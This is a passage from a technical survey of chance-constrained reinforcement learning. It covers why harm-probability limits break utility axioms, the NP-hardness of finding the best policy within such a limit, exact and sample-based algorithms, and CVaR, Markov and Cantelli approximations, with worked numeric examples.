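| Cautious or nothing, 50/50 | 2.5 | 0% | Yes |
| Bold or nothing, 50/50 | 5 | 1% | Yes |

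The cautious policy is preferred to the bold one because the bold one breaks the limit. But if we mix each policy half-and-half with doing nothing, both mixtures satisfy the limit, and the bold mixture is preferred because it has twice the expected reward. This reversal violates the independence axiom, so no utility function on trajectories can reproduce these preferences, however much memory it uses.

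The constraint violates continuity too. Let X be a 50/50 mixture of the cautious and bold policies, with an expected reward of 7.5 and a failure probability of exactly 1%. X ranks above the cautious policy, which ranks above the bold one. Continuity therefore requires some mixture of X and the bold policy to be exactly as good as the cautious policy. But any mixture with a nonzero chance of following the bold policy has a failure probability above 1%, so it ranks below the cautious policy. The only other mixture is X itself, which ranks above the cautious policy, so no mixture is equally good. Bowling and colleagues give similar counterexamples to both axioms for an MDP with a constraint on expected reward.

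### Putting a price on harm

The penalty approach from the previous section, which maximises E[R] − λp, is called the Lagrangian method. In the table's example, the cautious policy scores 5 and the bold policy scores 10 − 0.02λ, so they tie at λ = 250. The agent is always bold when λ is below 250, failing 2% of the time, and always cautious when λ is above 250, never failing. The constrained optimum is the 50/50 mixture, with an expected reward of 7.5 and a failure probability of 1%.

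Optimisation theory gives the critical penalty as the λ that minimises the largest value of E[R] − λ(p − δ) over all policies. The cautious policy gives 5 + 0.01λ and the bold policy gives 10 − 0.01λ. The larger of the two is smallest at λ = 250, where both equal 7.5. This is also the expected reward of the constrained optimum, so the method gives the correct expected reward.

As before, it doesn't single out the right policy, because all mixtures of the two tie at the critical penalty. Skalse and Abate show that this limitation is general, since an agent that mixes optimal actions in any proportions is still optimal. In their example, no Markov reward can make playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy. So when the constrained optimum has to randomise, a reward function can't express it uniquely, even on the weaker meaning.

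A designer might rule out randomising and look for the best deterministic policy within the limit. In the example this is the cautious policy, and any penalty λ above 250 makes it optimal. If we add a moderate policy with an expected reward of 6 and a failure probability of 1%, it becomes the best deterministic policy within the limit. But no penalty makes it optimal, because it beats the cautious policy only if λ is below 100 and the bold policy only if λ is above 400.

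The right penalty also depends on the environment. In the previous section, the cautious policy earned 0 instead of the 5 it earns in the table, and the critical penalty was 500. Suppose a designer sets λ = 300 because it keeps the agent cautious in the table's environment. If the bold policy's reward then rises to 20, the critical penalty becomes 750, and the agent starts to take the 2% risk. If instead the bold policy's reward falls to 6 and its failure probability to 0.5%, it satisfies the limit and earns more than the cautious policy. The agent still chooses the cautious policy, because the bold policy's reward after the penalty is 6 − 0.005 × 300 = 4.5, which is less than 5.

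A fixed penalty subtracts the same amount of reward for every failure, so the failure rate varies with how much the agent stands to gain. A chance constraint sets a maximum failure rate instead, and the penalty it implies varies. Designers who know how much harm a failure causes may therefore prefer a fixed penalty. If they know only what failure rate is acceptable, they have to recalculate the penalty whenever the environment changes.

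### Where the objectives sit in a wider hierarchy

*On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) compares 17 ways of specifying an objective. One formalism can express another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every policy ranking that the other can. The reward function may differ between environments, so this requires less than a single reward function that works everywhere.

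Whether a nonlinear function applies before or after averaging matters most for probability bounds. The target-probability objective applies a step function to each trajectory's total and then averages the results. Subramani and colleagues prove that objectives of this general type can express the same rankings as arbitrary functions from trajectories to numbers.

The test p ≤ δ averages over trajectories to get p, then applies a step at δ. Subramani and colleagues show that applying the step after averaging can rank policies in ways that the expected value of a function on trajectories cannot. In their example, an agent should produce a certain trajectory with at least a given probability but gets no credit for exceeding it. A function on trajectories can encourage that trajectory only by assigning it a higher value than the alternatives, and then a higher probability is always better.

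The full chance constraint depends on two averages, the expected reward and the failure probability, so it counts as a function of several expected returns. The last two rows of the table below assume that either harm is a single event or the state records the cost so far.

| Objective | Form | Place in the hierarchy | Axioms shown to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise expected reward | E[R] | Markov rewards | None |
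| Maximise P(C ≤ d) | Average of a step | Functions from trajectories to numbers | The fifth, unless the state records the cost so far |
| Pass or fail on p ≤ δ | Step of an average | Nonlinear functions of one expected return | Independence |
| Maximise E[R] subject to p ≤ δ | Function of two averages | Functions of several expected returns | Independence and continuity |

Discounting is a further complication, because the Markov rewards in this hierarchy always have a discount factor below 1. Suppose an agent operates forever in a single state and at each step takes a dangerous action with some fixed probability. The agent never causes harm if that probability is zero, but almost surely causes harm eventually if it is even slightly higher, so p jumps from 0 to 1. Subramani and colleagues note that discounted returns can't reproduce this jump because they change only gradually as the policy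 changes. Linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events, can reproduce it, because the objective is the probability that a statement such as "never enter a failure state" is true.

The hierarchy covers only policies without memory, although its negative results also hold for policies that use the history. It also does not show whether an algorithm can optimise a given objective in practice. Subramani and colleagues suspect that no formalism at the top of the hierarchy is tractable in general.

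### Is the constraint at fault, or the axioms?

Subramani and colleagues ask whether objectives beyond functions on trajectories would add much if preferences ought to satisfy independence and continuity. Requiring both would permit the target-probability objective but rule out the chance constraint.

The reversal above does lead to odd behaviour because, as with the shortcut in the previous section, a plan can satisfy the limit in advance and break it once the agent reaches the risky choice. If a fair coin determines whether the agent does nothing or has to choose between the cautious and bold policies, the agent would pay a fee before the toss to switch from a cautious plan to a bold one. If the agent then has to choose and applies the limit afresh, it would pay a second fee to switch back. It can avoid the second fee only by sticking to the bold plan and taking the 2% risk.

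The violation of continuity is also hard to defend as a statement of values. An agent under a 1% limit prefers a policy with a 1% chance of failure to one with a 1.0001% chance, however much more reward the second would earn. Few people who accept a 1% chance of harm for some benefit would think that an extra 0.0001 percentage points outweighs every possible benefit.

On the other side, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, argue that anyone who writes down a Markov reward forces their goals to obey all five axioms, and should ask whether that is appropriate. They doubt completeness, because some values may not be comparable, and they cite the Allais paradox as a challenge to independence. In one version of the paradox, many people prefer a guaranteed prize to a gamble with a higher average payout, but reverse their choice when both options carry the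 same large additional chance of winning nothing. The table of cautious and bold policies shows a similar pattern. The paradox shows that people violate independence, but not that they are right to. Relatedly, Bowling and colleagues distinguish the goals people express from how they behave in pursuing them.

A better defence of the chance constraint is that it needn't describe anyone's values. The axioms apply to a decision-maker who ranks outcomes, whereas a regulator who sets a limit is making a rule for systems that other people design. The regulator may be able to count failures but not to agree on how bad each one is or observe what the operator gains. Speed limits are similar, in that they can be defended without claiming that driving slightly too fast is worse than any delay, however long.

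The violations therefore count against treating the chance constraint as a complete description of what a designer wants, but much less against using it as a rule. The regulator still has to specify which runs count towards the failure rate, and whether the limit applies again once a run is under way, because a bold policy can satisfy a 1% limit when half of all runs do nothing.

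## How hard is it to compute the best policy within the bound?

Even when the designer knows every transition probability, the difficulty of computing the best policy depends on the constraint. If the constraint limits the average cost, a linear program finds the best policy in time polynomial in the size of the MDP. But the problem is NP-hard if the constraint limits the probability that the total cost exceeds d. An algorithm that solved every instance in polynomial time would also solve many packing, scheduling and routing problems for which nobody has found a fast algorithm, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

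### A packing problem in disguise

Xu and Mannor prove this for the target-probability objective by translating the knapsack problem into an MDP. In the knapsack problem, a hiker has to choose items that are valuable enough in total without exceeding the weight the pack can hold. Suppose the pack holds 5 kg, the hiker wants a total value of at least 8, and there are three items:

| Item | Weight (kg) | Value |
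|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 5 |
| C | 4 | 7 |

The only solution is A and B, which weigh exactly 5 kg and are worth exactly 8. A hiker who starts with the most valuable item, or with the one with the most value per kilogram, takes C and has no room for anything else. Three items have only eight combinations, but 50 have about 10¹⁵.

In Xu and Mannor's MDP, an agent passes the items one at a time. Skipping an item is safe and earns nothing. Taking an item of weight w earns its value, but the agent survives with probability 1/2^w. Otherwise it enters a bad state, where the penalty is so large that it can no longer reach the target. Survival probabilities multiply, so the weights in the exponents add. An agent that takes A and B survives with probability 1/4 × 1/8 = 1/32, or 1/2⁵. A set of items fits in the pack exactly when the agent's chance of surviving is at least 1/2⁵. So deciding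 whether some policy earns at least 8 with probability at least 1/32 is the same as deciding whether the hiker can fit items worth at least 8 in the pack.

The proof needs a small repair because translating the knapsack problem could take exponentially long. Knapsack problems are hard only when the numbers are large, and although a weight of a billion takes about 30 binary digits to write down, the probability 1/2^1,000,000,000 takes a billion. We can avoid this by using a survival probability of 2^(−w/M) for a weight w, where M is, say, 100 times the pack's capacity, and rounding it to enough digits.

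This change also makes the result more relevant to safety. In the original version the agent almost always fails, and even the best policy in the example succeeds with probability only 1/32. With M = 500, the best policy succeeds with probability 99.3%, and the question becomes whether the agent can reach its target with a failure probability of at most 0.7%. The problem is therefore still NP-hard when δ is small.

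Lu and Yi give a reduction for the chance constraint that needs no randomness in the environment. The agent passes the same items, and taking one adds its value to the reward and its weight to the cost, with d = 5. A deterministic policy takes the same set every time, so its failure probability is 0 or 1. For any δ below 1, it satisfies the chance constraint exactly when its items fit, and the best policy takes the most valuable set that fits.

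Randomising doesn't make the problem easier. The best randomised policy takes A and B with probability 1 − δ and all three items with probability δ, which gives an expected reward of 8 + 7δ. Anyone who can compute this reward can work out the 8 from it, which is the optimal value of the knapsack problem.

An average constraint is easier because the agent can take an item in only some runs, which counts as taking a fraction of it. If the average weight must be at most 5 kg, the agent can always take C and also take B one time in three. The average weight is then 4 + 1 = 5 kg and the expected value is about 8.7, but the agent carries 7 kg in a third of the runs.

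### Adding the running total to the state

An exact algorithm works well when the costs are small whole numbers, even though the problem is NP-hard in the worst case. It uses the state augmentation introduced earlier, where each state is a pair (s, x) of the original state and the cost so far. The only reward is 1, given at the end of a run if x ≤ d.

Let U_t(s, x) be the highest probability of finishing within the limit, starting from step t. After the last step, U is 1 if x ≤ d and 0 otherwise. For earlier steps,

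U_t(s, x) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) U_{t+1}(s′, x + c(s, a))

This is an ordinary Bellman equation, so an algorithm can solve it by working backwards.

Suppose the last step is the earlier choice between a certain cost of 4 and a gamble that costs 0 with probability 0.8 and 15 with probability 0.2, with d = 10. Then U is 1 if the cost so far is at most 6, because the certain option keeps the total within d. It is 0.8 if the cost so far is between 7 and 10, and 0 above that. In the step before, the agent chooses between a certain cost of 7 and a gamble that costs 0 with probability 0.7 and 12 with probability 0.3. The certain cost gives a success probability of 0.8, and the gamble gives 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7, so the agent should accept the cost of 7. An agent that minimised expected cost would gamble both times and succeed with probability only 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56.

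The algorithm saves work because it treats all histories with the same state, step and running total as one case. Xu and Mannor prove that no further information about the past would help, and note that their algorithm parallels the standard one for the knapsack problem. With 50 items and a capacity of 1,000, the knapsack algorithm fills in a table of about 50,000 entries instead of checking 10¹⁵ combinations.

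Xu and Mannor tested the method on a machine that deteriorates over 20 steps unless the operator pays to replace it. They computed the best policy for each of five cost limits, from 5 to 9, and simulated each policy 1,000 times. Each policy had the best chance of staying within its own limit.

### A linear program for the chance constraint

The limit δ applies across all runs, so working backwards isn't enough for the chance constraint. Xu and Mannor instead treat the augmented problem as a constrained MDP and solve it with a linear program.

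The unknowns in such a program are the probabilities y_t(s, x, a) that at step t the agent is in state s, has incurred a cost of x, and takes action a. The program maximises

Σ r(s, a) × y_t(s, x, a)

subject to these conditions:

- No probability is negative.
- The run starts in the given starting state with x = 0.
- The probability of being in (s′, x′) at step t + 1 equals the total probability of moving there from step t.
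- The probability of finishing with x > d is at most δ.

Every condition is linear in y. Given the program's optimal values, the policy chooses action a in (s, x) with probability y_t(s, x, a) divided by the sum of y_t(s, x, ·) over all actions.

For the previous section's example, the program has two unknowns, the probabilities of being cautious and bold. It maximises 5y_cautious + 10y_bold, where the two probabilities add up to 1 and 0.02 × y_bold ≤ 0.01. The solution is 0.5 each, the mixture that no fixed penalty could single out. Solving the program also gives the critical penalty of 250, because a small increase in δ raises the best expected reward by 250 times that increase.

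### How large the augmented problem gets

Both methods run in pseudo-polynomial time, which means that the running time is polynomial in the values of the numbers in the problem, such as the largest cost, but not in the number of digits needed to write them down. Raising the largest cost from 1,000 to 1,000,000 adds three digits to the problem's description but makes the table of running totals 1,000 times larger.

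With a horizon of 100 steps and whole-number costs from 0 to 1,000 per step, the total cost can be any whole number from 0 to 100,000, so each original state becomes 100,001 augmented states. An environment with 1,000 states then has about 100 million augmented states, and the algorithm must compute a value for each one at each of the 100 steps. If the designer also limits a second kind of harm with the same range of costs, the agent must track both totals, and each original state becomes about 10 billion augmented states.

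A low harm limit makes the table much smaller. Once x exceeds d, the run has failed, so the algorithm can combine all higher totals into a single "failed" level. With d = 500, each original state needs 502 levels, from 0 to 500 plus "failed". If harm is a single event, two levels are enough, and the linear program takes polynomial time. The problem is hard because the algorithm must distinguish many amounts of accumulated harm, so the hardness matters more for a budget of money or outage minutes than for a ban on deleting a customer's only copy of a file.

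Costs that aren't whole numbers have to be rounded. Xu and Mannor round the reward at each step down to a grid, and the equivalent for costs is to round up. Suppose an agent may spill at most 10 litres over 100 steps, and the designer rounds each spill up to the next 0.01 litres. Rounding then adds at most 1 litre to the total. The resulting policy keeps the true total within 10 litres at least as often as any policy could keep it within 9.

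The guarantee allows for an error in the harm limit, but it doesn't bound the loss in the probability of success. If the best policy usually spills 9.5 litres, rounding may make it look like a failure, and the algorithm may choose a policy with a much lower chance of success.

### Finding the lowest limit for a given δ

Sometimes a designer fixes δ and wants the lowest harm limit that some policy can meet, which is the same as minimising the value-at-risk. *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion* (Xia and Pan, 2025) splits this task into an outer search over limits and an inner problem that optimises a probability on augmented states. The paper focuses on rewards, then extends the method to costs.

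For costs, the algorithm starts with any policy and computes its VaR, say 50. It then looks for a policy that keeps the cost strictly below 50 with probability at least 1 − δ. If one exists, its VaR is lower, perhaps 42, and the algorithm repeats the search with that value. If none exists, the current policy is optimal. Xia and Pan prove that the search always ends, because it only needs to consider a finite number of deterministic policies and each new one has a lower VaR.

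When costs are whole numbers, a simpler method is to have the state record the remaining budget, d − x, instead of x. One backward pass then gives the best success probability for every starting budget, and the designer can pick the smallest budget that reaches 1 − δ. Xia and Pan reject this kind of exhaustive calculation because the number of possible totals grows too quickly. For example, ten different step costs with no common unit can add up to about 4 trillion different totals over 100 steps. Their algorithm avoids checking every possible limit, but it must still track the running total in each round.

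### When the transition probabilities are unknown

If the designer doesn't know the transition probabilities, an algorithm has to estimate them, and errors in the estimates could make an unsafe policy look safe. Lu and Yi address this for discounted runs with no end. They assume known rewards and costs, and a simulator that can produce a random next state for any state and action. Their method constructs an upper bound on a policy's failure probability, which they call a Bellman distributional certificate.

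**Rounding.** The algorithm cuts the run off after H steps, where H is large enough that later discounted costs total at most a small allowance. It subtracts this allowance from d and converts the rest into budget units, rounding down to a whole number. It rounds the cost of each step up to a whole number of units. If the agent doesn't exhaust the rounded budget, the true cost is at most d, so the rounded failure probability is never lower than the true one.

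**Recursion.** Let q_h(s, m) be the probability that a given policy will exhaust the budget if it is in state s at step h with m units left. After the last step, q is 1 if the budget is exhausted and 0 otherwise. For earlier steps,

q_h(s, m) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) q_{h+1}(s′, m − w)

where a is the policy's action and w is its rounded cost.

The learner draws n samples for each state and action, and considers every transition model that is statistically compatible with them. At each step of the recursion, it assumes the worst case by using the compatible transition probabilities that make failure most likely. Some compatible models include transitions to states that never appeared in the samples. In Lu and Yi's main experiment, where n = 1,000, up to 3% of transitions can go to such states.

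The algorithm then picks the policy with the highest estimated reward among those whose worst-case failure probability is below δ by a set margin. If no policy qualifies, it returns "unresolved".

Lu and Yi's confidence sets apply to individual transitions. If the true transition probabilities all lie within their sets, the certificate is valid for every policy at once, including one the algorithm chose after looking at the data. Testing each candidate policy separately would be simpler, but there may be exponentially many candidates, and some would pass by luck.

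Lu and Yi prove that, apart from constant and logarithmic factors, the number of samples needed is at most

|S| × |A| × [ 1/((1 − γ)³ε²) + 1/((1 − γ)ρ²) ]

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. With high probability, the chosen policy then has a failure probability of at most δ. Its expected reward is also within ε of the best that any policy can achieve with a rounded failure probability of at most δ − ρ, apart from any error made by the planner. The ε term is the usual number of samples needed to learn a good policy in an MDP with no constraint, and the ρ term is the extra price of certifying safety near the boundary.

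The proof assumes that each action has a limited number of possible next states. It also assumes a planning oracle, a procedure that finds a nearly optimal policy among those that pass the certificate. Lu and Yi don't claim that such a procedure can run in polynomial time, and their reduction from knapsack shows that exact planning is NP-hard. The theorem therefore bounds the data the learner needs but not the computation.

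In the experiments, the algorithm could check every candidate policy. The main experiment simulated a power grid in which a battery charges and discharges to avoid overloading the lines. It had 880 combinations of state and action and only 145 candidate policies. The limit on discounted overloads was d = 0.30, with δ = 15%. The algorithm returned no policy with 1,000 samples per combination, almost always returned one with 1,500, and chose the best candidate in all 60 trials with 5,000. All 599 policies it returned across the experiment met the bound.

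Lu and Yi compared this with a safe approximation that uses Markov's inequality to cap the average cost at δ × d. The approximation returned no policy until there were 20,000 samples per combination. Even with a million, its expected reward was 0.2% below that of the best candidate. In a smaller synthetic problem with δ = 13%, the gap was about 11%, so the reward lost by capping the average varies greatly between environments.

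Rounding can also overstate a run's harm. In the grid experiment, it could add as much as 0.077 to a run's total, about a quarter of the harm limit, so some runs with true totals between 0.223 and 0.30 might count as failures. Rounding to a finer grid would reduce this error but require a larger table.

### What happens when δ is small

The margin ρ cannot be larger than δ, because the comparison policy's failure probability must be at most δ − ρ and cannot be negative. A small δ therefore requires a small ρ, which makes the safety term large because it grows with 1/ρ². With 1,000 state-action pairs and γ = 0.99, the term is at least 10¹¹ samples when δ is one in a thousand and at least 10¹⁷ when δ is one in a million, even without the constant and logarithmic factors.

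These figures are upper bounds on the number of samples needed, so fewer may be enough. For the grid experiment, where ρ was 0.35%, the safety term alone is about 480 million samples, but the algorithm almost always found a policy using 1.3 million in total.

Lu and Yi also prove a lower bound with the same two terms, and conclude that both are unavoidable. However, their proof of the safety term uses a family of environments in which even the safest policy fails 22% to 24% of the time, and sets δ to that failure rate plus ρ. The proof shows that some problems with δ above 22% need a number of samples proportional to 1/ρ², but it doesn't cover a δ of 0.1%.

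A small δ may be less demanding than the formula suggests. Estimating a probability p to within ρ takes roughly p(1 − p)/ρ² independent trials. When p is about 0.22, this is proportional to 1/ρ². But if p and ρ are both half of δ, the number of trials is only about 2/δ, which for δ = 0.1% is 2,000 instead of millions. This calculation is for testing one fixed policy, and Lu and Yi's theorems don't show whether a learner that has to search for a safe policy can do as well.

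Rare failures also weaken the guarantees for algorithms that optimise a quantile directly. *Optimistic Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Objectives* (Alipour-Vaezi, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) bounds the regret of an agent that learns over many episodes to maximise a chosen quantile of its return. Regret is the total amount by which the agent's policies fall short of the best achievable quantile. The bound grows with the square root of the number of episodes, so the average shortfall per episode eventually approaches zero. But the bound contains the factor (2/κ)^(H+1), where H is the number of steps in an episode and κ is at most the smallest nonzero probability of any particular return.

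If some policy has a 0.1% chance of a disastrous total, κ can be no more than 0.001. For episodes of ten steps, the factor is then at least 2,000¹¹, or about 10³⁶, which makes the bound useless for any realistic number of episodes. Alipour-Vaezi and colleagues leave open whether the exponential dependence on H is necessary. As with Lu and Yi's oracle, their algorithm includes a planning step for which they don't yet have a concrete solver.

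These exact algorithms all store at least one number for every state. That is feasible for a power grid model with 176 states, but the state of a software agent includes the contents of every file it can change, so no table could list every state. Xu and Mannor say designers can apply existing approximate methods for large MDPs to the augmented problem, but the resulting policy may be neither optimal nor within the bound.

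## What do learning algorithms optimise instead?

When a system has too many states for an exact algorithm, designers use a neural network as the policy and improve it by trial and error. Training the network directly on the failure probability, p = P(C > d), is hard because a good policy fails so rarely that most batches of training runs contain few or no failures to learn from. Most algorithms therefore limit a different quantity that is easier to estimate. Ideally, keeping this quantity within its limit guarantees that p ≤ δ.

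### Training on the failure probability

A policy network takes in the state and gives a probability for each action. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, a long list of numbers written θ. A policy-gradient method runs the current policy N times, estimates how a small change in each parameter would affect the objective, and moves θ a short way in the direction that improves the objective. The list of estimated effects is the gradient.

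To find the gradient of p, start with the probability of a single trajectory. This is the product of the probability of the starting state, the transition probabilities, and the probabilities π(a | s) that the policy gives to the actions it took. Only the last group depends on θ. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the gradient of the trajectory's log-probability is

S = ∇ log π(a₀ | s₀) + ∇ log π(a₁ | s₁) + …

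S is the trajectory's score, the direction in which θ must move to make that trajectory more likely. The gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm, so adding up over all trajectories gives

∇p = E[1{C > d} × S]

where the failure indicator 1{C > d} is 1 if the trajectory fails and 0 otherwise. The algorithm can therefore reduce p by moving θ against the scores of the failures it has seen, without knowing the transition probabilities.

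A policy must also earn reward. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (Chow, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2015) gives policy-gradient algorithms for both chance constraints and CVaR constraints. The algorithms penalise constraint violations with a weight λ, which they raise while the policy breaks the limit and lower otherwise, so the designer doesn't have to guess the right penalty. The paper proves that the algorithms converge to locally optimal policies, provided that some policy satisfies the constraint by some margin. No small change in θ would improve a locally optimal policy, although a very different policy might still be better.

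As an alternative to their model-based method, Lu and Yi train a policy on the failure probability. The algorithm targets a failure probability of δ − 2ρ rather than δ, to leave room for error. It then tests the trained policy on fresh trajectories and returns "unresolved" if the policy fails. The guarantee for the training phase is again local, so it doesn't bound the gap to the best policy or ensure that the trained policy will pass the test.

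### Why rare failures give almost no signal

The simplest estimate of p is the fraction of the N runs that fail. Its variance is p(1 − p)/N. To compare the noise with the quantity itself, divide by p²:

relative variance = (1 − p)/(pN) ≈ 1/(pN)

If p is 1/10,000 and N is 10,000, the relative variance is about 1, so the standard deviation of the estimate is about as large as p. About 37% of such batches contain no failures. Reducing the standard deviation to a tenth of p would take a million runs for each update of θ.

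The gradient is at least as noisy, because only failing runs contribute to it. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, show that its relative variance is

K/(pN) − 1/N

where K is the mean squared length of the failing runs' scores, divided by the squared length of their mean. K equals 1 if all failing runs have the same score and is larger if their scores point in different directions.

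Rare failures also make updates to the multiplier λ erratic. Suppose that the failure probability p and the limit δ are both 1/10,000 and the algorithm uses 1,000 runs per update. About 90% of batches contain no failures, and in those batches λ falls slightly and the constraint contributes nothing to the gradient. A batch with one failure has an observed failure rate ten times the limit, so λ rises by nine times as much as it falls after a batch with none. Although the policy stays exactly at the limit, the algorithm relaxes the constraint for long periods and then tightens it suddenly because of a single run.

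### Three safe approximations

The noise arises because the failure indicator is 0 for both a run with C = 0 and a run with C just below d. Safe approximations replace the indicator with a function of C that is never smaller than the indicator. The average of such a function is an upper bound on p, so keeping that average at or below δ enforces the chance constraint. The three main approximations use a straight line, a line with a kink, and a parabola.

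For a non-negative cost C, Markov's inequality gives p ≤ E[C]/d, where p is the probability that C reaches the threshold d. The designer can therefore keep p at or below δ by capping the average cost at δ × d.

**CVaR** uses a line that stays at 0 until the cost reaches some level η below d, and then rises to 1 at C = d. Writing (x)⁺ for the larger of x and 0, this function is (C − η)⁺/(d − η), so

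p ≤ E[(C − η)⁺]/(d − η)

Requiring the right-hand side to be at most δ and rearranging gives

η + E[(C − η)⁺]/δ ≤ d

Any η for which this holds proves that p ≤ δ, so the designer should choose the one that makes the left-hand side smallest. Raising η by a small amount increases the first term by that amount and reduces the second by P(C > η)/δ times as much. For continuous costs, these effects balance when P(C > η) = δ, which means that η is the value-at-risk. The second term is then the average amount by which the worst fraction δ of runs exceeds η, so the whole left-hand side is the average cost of those runs, or the CVaR. Rockafellar and Uryasev published this formula in 2000:

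CVaR = min over η of { η + E[(C − η)⁺]/δ }

Setting η = 0 recovers the Markov condition. The CVaR condition, which uses the best η, is therefore never stricter than the Markov one.

**Cantelli's inequality** uses the mean μ and variance σ² of the cost. Let m = d − μ be the margin between the average cost and the harm limit, and suppose it is positive. For any u ≥ 0, the parabola

((C − μ + u)/(m + u))²

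is never negative, and it is at least 1 whenever C ≥ d. Its average is (σ² + u²)/(m + u)², which is smallest at u = σ²/m. Substituting this value gives

p ≤ σ²/(σ² + m²)

No bound that uses only the mean and variance can be tighter if costs may take any real value.

Tangri and Calliess explain that Cantelli's condition amounts to requiring CVaR ≤ d for every distribution with the given mean and variance. It is therefore at least as strict as the CVaR condition for the actual distribution. Neither Cantelli's condition nor Markov's is always stricter. If a policy's cost averages 50 with a standard deviation of 5, and d is 100, Cantelli's bound is about 1% and Markov's is 50%. But if a policy's cost is 500 with probability 0.003 and otherwise zero, with the same d, Markov's bound is 1.5% and Cantelli's is about 7%.

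### The approximations on one policy

Suppose a policy's cost is 500 with probability 0.005, 20 with probability 0.01, and 0 otherwise. The harm limit is d = 100 and the allowed failure probability is δ = 0.02. Only the cost of 500 exceeds d, so the true failure probability is 0.005, a quarter of what the constraint allows.

The average cost is 500 × 0.005 + 20 × 0.01 = 2.7, so Markov's bound is 0.027. The worst 2% of runs are the 0.5% that cost 500, the 1% that cost 20, and another 0.5% that cost nothing. Their average cost is 2.7/0.02 = 135, which is the CVaR. The variance is about 1,247 and the margin is 97.3, so Cantelli's bound is 1,247/(1,247 + 97.3²), or about 0.116. All three approximations reject this policy even though it complies.

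The last column of the table shows how probable the cost of 500 could become before the policy failed each condition, with the probability of the cost of 20 held at 0.01.

| Condition | Value | Limit | Verdict | Largest permitted probability of a cost of 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance constraint | 0.005 | 0.02 | Accept | 2% |
| Markov | 0.027 | 0.02 | Reject | 0.36% |
| CVaR | 135 | 100 | Reject | 0.36% |
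| Cantelli | 0.116 | 0.02 | Reject | 0.08% |

Markov and CVaR give the same condition here because fewer than 2% of runs have any cost. The value-at-risk is then 0, so the best η in the CVaR formula is also 0, which gives Markov's condition. CVaR improves on Markov only if costs are common enough to make the value-at-risk positive.

The approximations also depend on the size of the failures. If the 500 became 120, the true failure probability would still be 0.005, but Markov's bound would fall to 0.008, the CVaR to 40, and Cantelli's bound to about 0.008, so the policy would satisfy all three approximations. This sensitivity helps a designer who cares about severity, because a chance constraint treats a cost of 101 and a cost of a million as equally bad. But it can also leave a policy trained on one of these conditions with a failure rate far below δ, by an amount that depends on the distribution.

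### Learning from the worst runs

CVaR gives the algorithm something to learn from even when no run fails, because every batch has a worst fraction. For costs, the estimated gradient is

∇CVaR ≈ (1/(δN)) × Σ (Cᵢ − η) Sᵢ

where the sum covers the runs whose cost exceeds the estimated value-at-risk η. With N = 1,000 and δ = 0.02, about 20 runs contribute. A run that costs 90 when d is 100 can be one of them, so the policy can learn from near misses.

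The other 980 runs have no effect on the gradient, so its relative variance is proportional to 1/(δN). This is smaller than 1/(pN) when the policy is much safer than it needs to be, but it also grows as δ shrinks. At δ = 1/10,000, an average of only 0.1 runs in a batch of 1,000 affect the gradient.

*Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (Luo and Delage, 2026) describes two further weaknesses. Since only the worst runs count, the agent can't learn from its successes, which slows training. The gradient can also vanish if the worst runs all have the same outcome. Suppose harm is a single event with a cost of 1, the policy causes it in 5% of runs, and δ is 2%. The worst 2% of runs all cost 1, so η is 1 and every term Cᵢ − η is 0. The gradient is therefore 0, even though the policy causes harm two and a half times as often as it should. The CVaR of such an event with probability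 p is p/δ when p is below δ and 1 when p is higher, so reducing p slightly from 5% doesn't change it.

One remedy is to sample dangerous conditions more often, but this works only if the designer controls the environment's randomness, as in a simulator. Another caps each run's return at the target quantile and divides the capped total into step-by-step rewards, so that every run contributes. Luo and Delage replace part of the CVaR objective with the average of the quantiles in the tail, which equals CVaR. Unlike CVaR, quantiles satisfy a form of the Bellman equation, so the algorithm can update its quantile estimates from every step of every run. In their experiments, this substantially improved on the ordinary CVaR gradient. However, their method maximises the CVaR of the reward rather than enforcing a limit on harm, and making better use of the data can't reveal a kind of catastrophe that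 never occurred in it.

Some algorithms apply CVaR to a quantity other than the cumulative cost C. *Long-Run Conditional Value at Risk Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) learns from a single continuing run and minimises the CVaR of the cost in one time step once the system has settled down. As Wang and colleagues point out, this criterion doesn't distinguish isolated bad periods from clusters. A power supply that fails for 88 separate hours a year would get the same score as one that fails for 88 hours in a row, although only the second might exceed a limit on the total outage in any one week.

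### The margin that Cantelli's inequality requires

Cantelli's bound avoids the worst fraction altogether, because the mean and variance depend on every run with a nonzero cost. In exchange, it requires a large margin. The bound σ²/(σ² + m²) is at most δ exactly when

m ≥ σ × √(1/δ − 1)

For δ = 0.02 the square root is 7, so the average cost must be at least seven standard deviations below the harm limit. The next table compares this with the margin that would be enough if costs were normally distributed.

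| Allowed failure probability δ | Margin under Cantelli | Margin under a normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7 standard deviations | 2.1 |
| 0.1% | 32 | 3.1 |
| One in a million | 1,000 | 4.8 |

The gap is so wide because Cantelli's inequality must hold for every distribution with the given mean and variance. The worst case is a distribution with two outcomes, in which a fraction δ of runs land exactly on the limit and the rest all have the same lower cost. Few systems behave like that. Assuming a normal distribution removes most of the margin, but the resulting bound is safe only if the assumption is right.

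### The Canary experiments

Tangri and Calliess built a learning algorithm around Cantelli's inequality and named it Canary. To train on the variance, it needs the average of C², which isn't a sum of step costs. But if the cost so far is y and the next step costs c, the square of the total grows by

(y + c)² − y² = c² + 2yc

With y in the state, this increase is an ordinary per-step cost. The variance also involves the square of the average cost, which no per-step cost can reproduce, even with a larger state, so Canary approximates it separately.

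The rest of the algorithm extends Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which keeps each update small so that data from the old policy remain informative about the new one. Tangri and Calliess bound how badly a single update can violate the Cantelli condition. This bound ignores estimation errors and grows without limit as the discount factor for costs approaches 1. It therefore gives no guarantee for the experiments, which don't discount costs.

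The experiments used three simulated environments:

- In EcoAnt, a four-legged robot runs forward on a limited battery. The cost is the energy it uses, with d = 150.
- In PointGoal, a robot travels to a target while avoiding hazardous areas, with d = 100.
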